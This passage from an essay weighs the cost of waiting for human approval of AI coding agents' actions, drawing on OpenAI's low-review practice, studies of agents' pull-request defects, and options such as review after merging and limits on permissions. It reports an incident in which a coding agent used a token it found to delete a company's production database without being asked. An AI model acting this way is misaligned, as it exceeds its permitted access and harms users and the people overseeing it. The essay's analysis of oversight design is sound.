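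In these terms, Lopopolo's case for correcting mistakes instead of waiting is that $D$ is small and $C(W)$ is large. That is plausible for his team at OpenAI. Hundreds of people inside the company and some outside testers used its internal beta, so the team could usually fix a bad change before it hurt a paying customer.

The team removed most of the waiting for people but kept other checks. Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the change until those agents approve it. Automated rules enforce the structure of the code, such as which parts may depend on which. If a test fails at random, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the merge. Codex often merges the change itself and calls in a person only when a decision needs human judgment. A later Latent Space interview with Lopopolo, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, has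 "0% human review" in its title.

Delay had caused the team real trouble. In a later talk, Lopopolo described large overlapping changes that produced merge conflicts, and pull requests that stayed open longer because they were waiting for human review. The team also divided the code into 750 packages with strict boundaries, so most changes affect only a small part of it. This reduces conflicts whether or not anyone has to approve the changes, so it is hard to tell how much the team gained by removing the approval gates.

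Corrections weren't especially quick at the start, either. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the agents' poor code. For three engineers who each produced 3.5 pull requests a day, that comes to about 27 minutes per pull request. That is long enough for a short review of each one, though review wouldn't have prevented all of the cleanup. Lopopolo says the Friday cleanups didn't scale. Agents now look for departures from a set of written rules and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

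Lopopolo warns against minimal gates at low throughput, and the dependency update shows one reason why. In a quiet repository, a day's wait costs 26 cents, so skipping approval saves almost nothing. A mistake may also stay there longer, because nobody is working on the surrounding code. Lopopolo adds that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without similar investment in tools and checks, and that his own team doesn't yet know how coherent its code will stay over years.

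### When there is no cheap correction

Approval in advance makes most sense when an error is irreversible, expensive or hard to notice. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent made a single call to the cloud provider Railway that deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It found an access token on the user's machine and decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted the data immediately. Railway later recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour period to every deletion.

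That change makes approval less urgent, because a company can let an agent delete something and still reverse the deletion the next day. But it helps only if someone looks within 48 hours. A team that takes ten days to read its agents' requests would find the mistake after the data was gone.

Reversing an action also doesn't reverse everything that followed from it. Before the recovery, some of PocketOS's customers couldn't find the records of people who had come to collect their cars, and restoring the database couldn't make up for the time those people lost that morning. Similarly, a team can undo a code change that makes refunds a hundred times too large, but it then has to ask customers to return the money.

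Errors that are hard to notice also need approval in advance, because a team can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about. If a program crashes, somebody will probably fix it that day, but the clinic may not notice a duplicate order for months.

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending every action to a person isn't necessarily the safest policy. He collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and had a language model score the risk of each. An unnecessary question to the reviewer added 1 penalty point, while letting a forbidden action run added 50. With those penalties and a reviewer who never made mistakes, asking about almost everything gave the lowest total.

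Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires. She judges the first 25 requests perfectly, and her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. The best policy sent her 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when she was sent everything. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the simulation can't show where a real reviewer's limit lies. But if people do read less carefully as requests pile up, a team can make approval of a database deletion safer by not asking for approval of routine updates.

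### Does agents' code have more defects without human review?

The case for removing approval from ordinary code changes would be stronger if unreviewed changes turned out as well as reviewed ones. The available studies mostly compare agents with people or with other agents, rather than reviewed changes with unreviewed ones.

*Who Finishes the Job?* followed each merged pull request for 30 days and looked for later changes that fixed a problem the request had introduced. Such fixes followed 3.7% of agents' requests and 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The study cites an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, but it doesn't test whether the missing reviews explain the difference.

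The paper's findings on review are mixed. Across all repositories, agents' pull requests that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and received fewer comments. Within a single repository, after adjusting for the number of files, pull requests with more review activity were more likely to need a fix, and time under review had no significant effect. Difficult changes probably attract more comments and also go wrong more often, so comparisons like these can't isolate what review prevents.

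*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used much of the same data but counted reversals within 90 days of a merge. The reversal rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people, 12.5% for Copilot and 14.5% for Devin. Only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests had any review record, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's, yet Copilot's reversal rate was about twice as high.

That result is only tentative support for merging without review. People may have given Codex easier tasks. Kraishan counted a reversal whenever someone saved a change with a revert-style message to the file the pull request had altered most, so some of these reversals may have undone other people's work on the same file. The two studies' results for Codex also conflict. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, its merged requests were more likely to need a fix (5.5%) than those of any other agent. The results may differ because teams using Codex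 tend to repair a faulty change with another change instead of reversing it.

The roughly flat rate of reversals at He and colleagues' company, where careful review became less common, is similarly weak evidence. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) checked agents' bug fixes with an automated tool that detects code problems, and found that fast merging and high acceptance rates were not consistently associated with good code after the merge. It recommends automated analysis before merging, with extra attention to large changes.

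Review by other agents, which Lopopolo's team relies on, also has little direct evidence behind it. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) analyzed 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. Contributors abandoned 35% of the AI-reviewed requests and 22% of the human-reviewed ones. These differences may not mean that AI review is worse, because a reviewer who rejects bad code also lowers the merge rate, and projects may leave their least important requests to AI.

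These studies don't establish whether human review prevents many defects in agents' code or whether teams can safely drop it. They do suggest that most merged changes need no recorded fix within a month, which makes it reasonable to merge first when mistakes are easy to reverse. An average defect rate is little help in deciding whether to let an agent delete a database, because one bad case can outweigh hundreds of good ones.

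### Ways to wait less

Between minimal gates and approval of every step, a team has several options. They reduce different parts of $C(W)$ and bring different risks:

| Option | Delay cost it removes | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Review after merging | Conflicts before the merge, late delivery | Errors reach users before a person has read the change |
| Advance approval within limits | All waiting for actions inside the limits | The limits leave out something important |
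| Faster decisions for urgent requests | The most expensive hours of waiting | Other requests wait longer and go out of date |
| Smaller changes | Long reviews and some conflicts | Nobody judges the parts as a whole |
| Discarding old proposals and generating them again | Repairs to outdated work | The new version contains new errors |

#### Review after merging

The agent merges its change once the tests pass, and a person reviews it later. Other developers build on the new code straight away, so the change can't diverge from the main code while it waits for review.

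However, the same drift makes a merged change harder to undo. With 50 merges a day, the large feature has a 78% chance of a conflict if it waits ten days to merge, and about the same chance if it merges at once and somebody tries to remove it ten days later. But the team only has to remove bad changes. If it removes 5% of changes, about 4% of all changes lead to a conflict, compared with 78% if they all wait ten days to merge.

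The team can merge a feature but keep it switched off until someone has reviewed it. This avoids merge conflicts and limits the harm to users, although the feature still reaches them late. This approach doesn't work for a change to shared code that everything else already uses.

Review after merging also needs a deadline. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, so a reviewer who starts after ten days will often find problems that others have already found. Once a change is live, nobody is waiting for the review, so the reviewer can easily end up never doing it.

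#### Advance approval within limits

A person can approve a class of actions before any agent requests one. A team might allow every minor dependency update whose tests pass, and the clinic might allow orders at up to \$48 per filter. The clinic's agent can then buy the filters within seconds of reading the price, which avoids nearly all of the \$142 that a four-hour wait costs.

If several agents share the permission, the clinic needs a limit on their total spending as well as conditions on each order. Without that limit, five purchasing agents that may each spend \$9,600 could spend \$48,000 in total.

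Software has to enforce the limits, because an agent can ignore or misread an instruction. The token the agent used at PocketOS gave access to everything in the user's Railway account. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also offers tokens restricted to one project or one environment. With a token that worked only in a test environment, the agent couldn't have deleted the production database.

Thoughtworks' *The code review is dead... long live the code review* argues for putting more of the review effort into tests, security policies and rules about the code's structure, and for calling in a person when an agent breaks one of them. This is a consultancy's opinion, without measurements. The proposal moves the human decision to a time when no agent is waiting for it. Writing good rules takes longer than approving one request, so the proposal works best for actions that agents repeat often.

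#### Faster decisions for urgent requests

Reinertsen recommends starting with the work that has the highest cost of delay per unit of scarce time, which for approvals is the reviewer's time. Suppose a reviewer has two pull requests, A and B. A takes two hours to review, and each hour before she decides costs \$40. B takes half an hour to review, and each hour of delay costs \$30. B has the higher hourly cost of delay per hour of review time (\$60, compared with \$20 for A), so under this rule she reviews B first.

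Reviewing B first saves \$40 for the same amount of work, even though A looks more urgent. If she reviews A first, the two requests lose $2 \times 40 + 2.5 \times 30 = \$155$. If she starts with B, they lose $0.5 \times 30 + 2.5 \times 40 = \$115$. B goes first because it loses \$60 per hour of delay for each hour of review it needs, compared with \$20 for A.

The calculation for the purchase should also include the risk that its facts become outdated. If an important change happens every 12 hours on average and repairing the resulting error costs \$500, the first hour of delay costs about \$42, even though the clinic is in no hurry for the filters. After a day, such a change has probably already happened, so another hour adds less than \$6. Ranking requests strictly by the cost of another hour's delay would then put the purchase behind newer requests, but it would be better to refresh the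 price or cancel the order.

Routine requests can wait indefinitely if urgent ones keep arriving. People also learn to call their own requests urgent. A team can reduce both problems by setting a maximum wait for routine work and by asking for the cost of delay in dollars instead of an urgency label.

#### Smaller changes

In Ogenrwot and Businge's data, agents' smallest pull requests had conflicts about a third as often as large ones. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) also found that unmerged requests tended to change more lines and files than merged ones, and failed more automated checks. Those differences in size were small, and large requests may simply be for harder tasks. Still, a reviewer can fit a short change between other tasks, so it may not wait as long for approval.

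Splitting one change into five dependent parts adds four approval delays, unless the agent builds each part on the previous one without waiting for approval. Even then, a reviewer who reads the parts on different days has to refamiliarize herself with the change each time. If that takes ten minutes, reviewing the five parts takes 40 minutes longer than reviewing the whole change at once.

A reviewer may also approve five reasonable parts of a feature that the team shouldn't build, so someone needs to judge the whole design before the first part merges. If a plan governs the work, Lopopolo recommends treating it as a separate document that a person reads carefully, because approving an unread plan can commit the agent to bad instructions.

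#### Discarding and regenerating

When a proposal has gone out of date, the agent can redo the task from the current code instead of repairing its old work. If the large feature took four hours of agent time at \$5 an hour, redoing it costs \$20. That is attractive when the old version conflicts with the current code in many places. For one or two simple conflicts, repairing the old version is quicker and leaves more of it unchanged.

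When the agent regenerates the feature matters more than the cost of the tokens. If the new version waits another ten days, the team has the same problem again. If the agent does the work in the four hours before a scheduled review, the chance of a conflict is about 2.5%. Regenerating the feature doesn't recover the ten days already lost, so a feature that has missed its release still costs the company \$700.

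Lopopolo describes a related practice, in which a team has agents write several versions of the code and keeps the one that solves the problem. He thinks the goals and constraints that people set have more lasting value than any one version. The practice works only if people write those goals and constraints down. Otherwise, the versions may differ in ways that nobody chose.

The new version also needs a complete review, because approval of the old code doesn't establish that the new code is correct. Regenerating therefore wastes the least effort before anyone has read the first version. If someone has read it, the team should add that reviewer's comments to the task before the agent starts again, or the new version may repeat a mistake the reviewer found.
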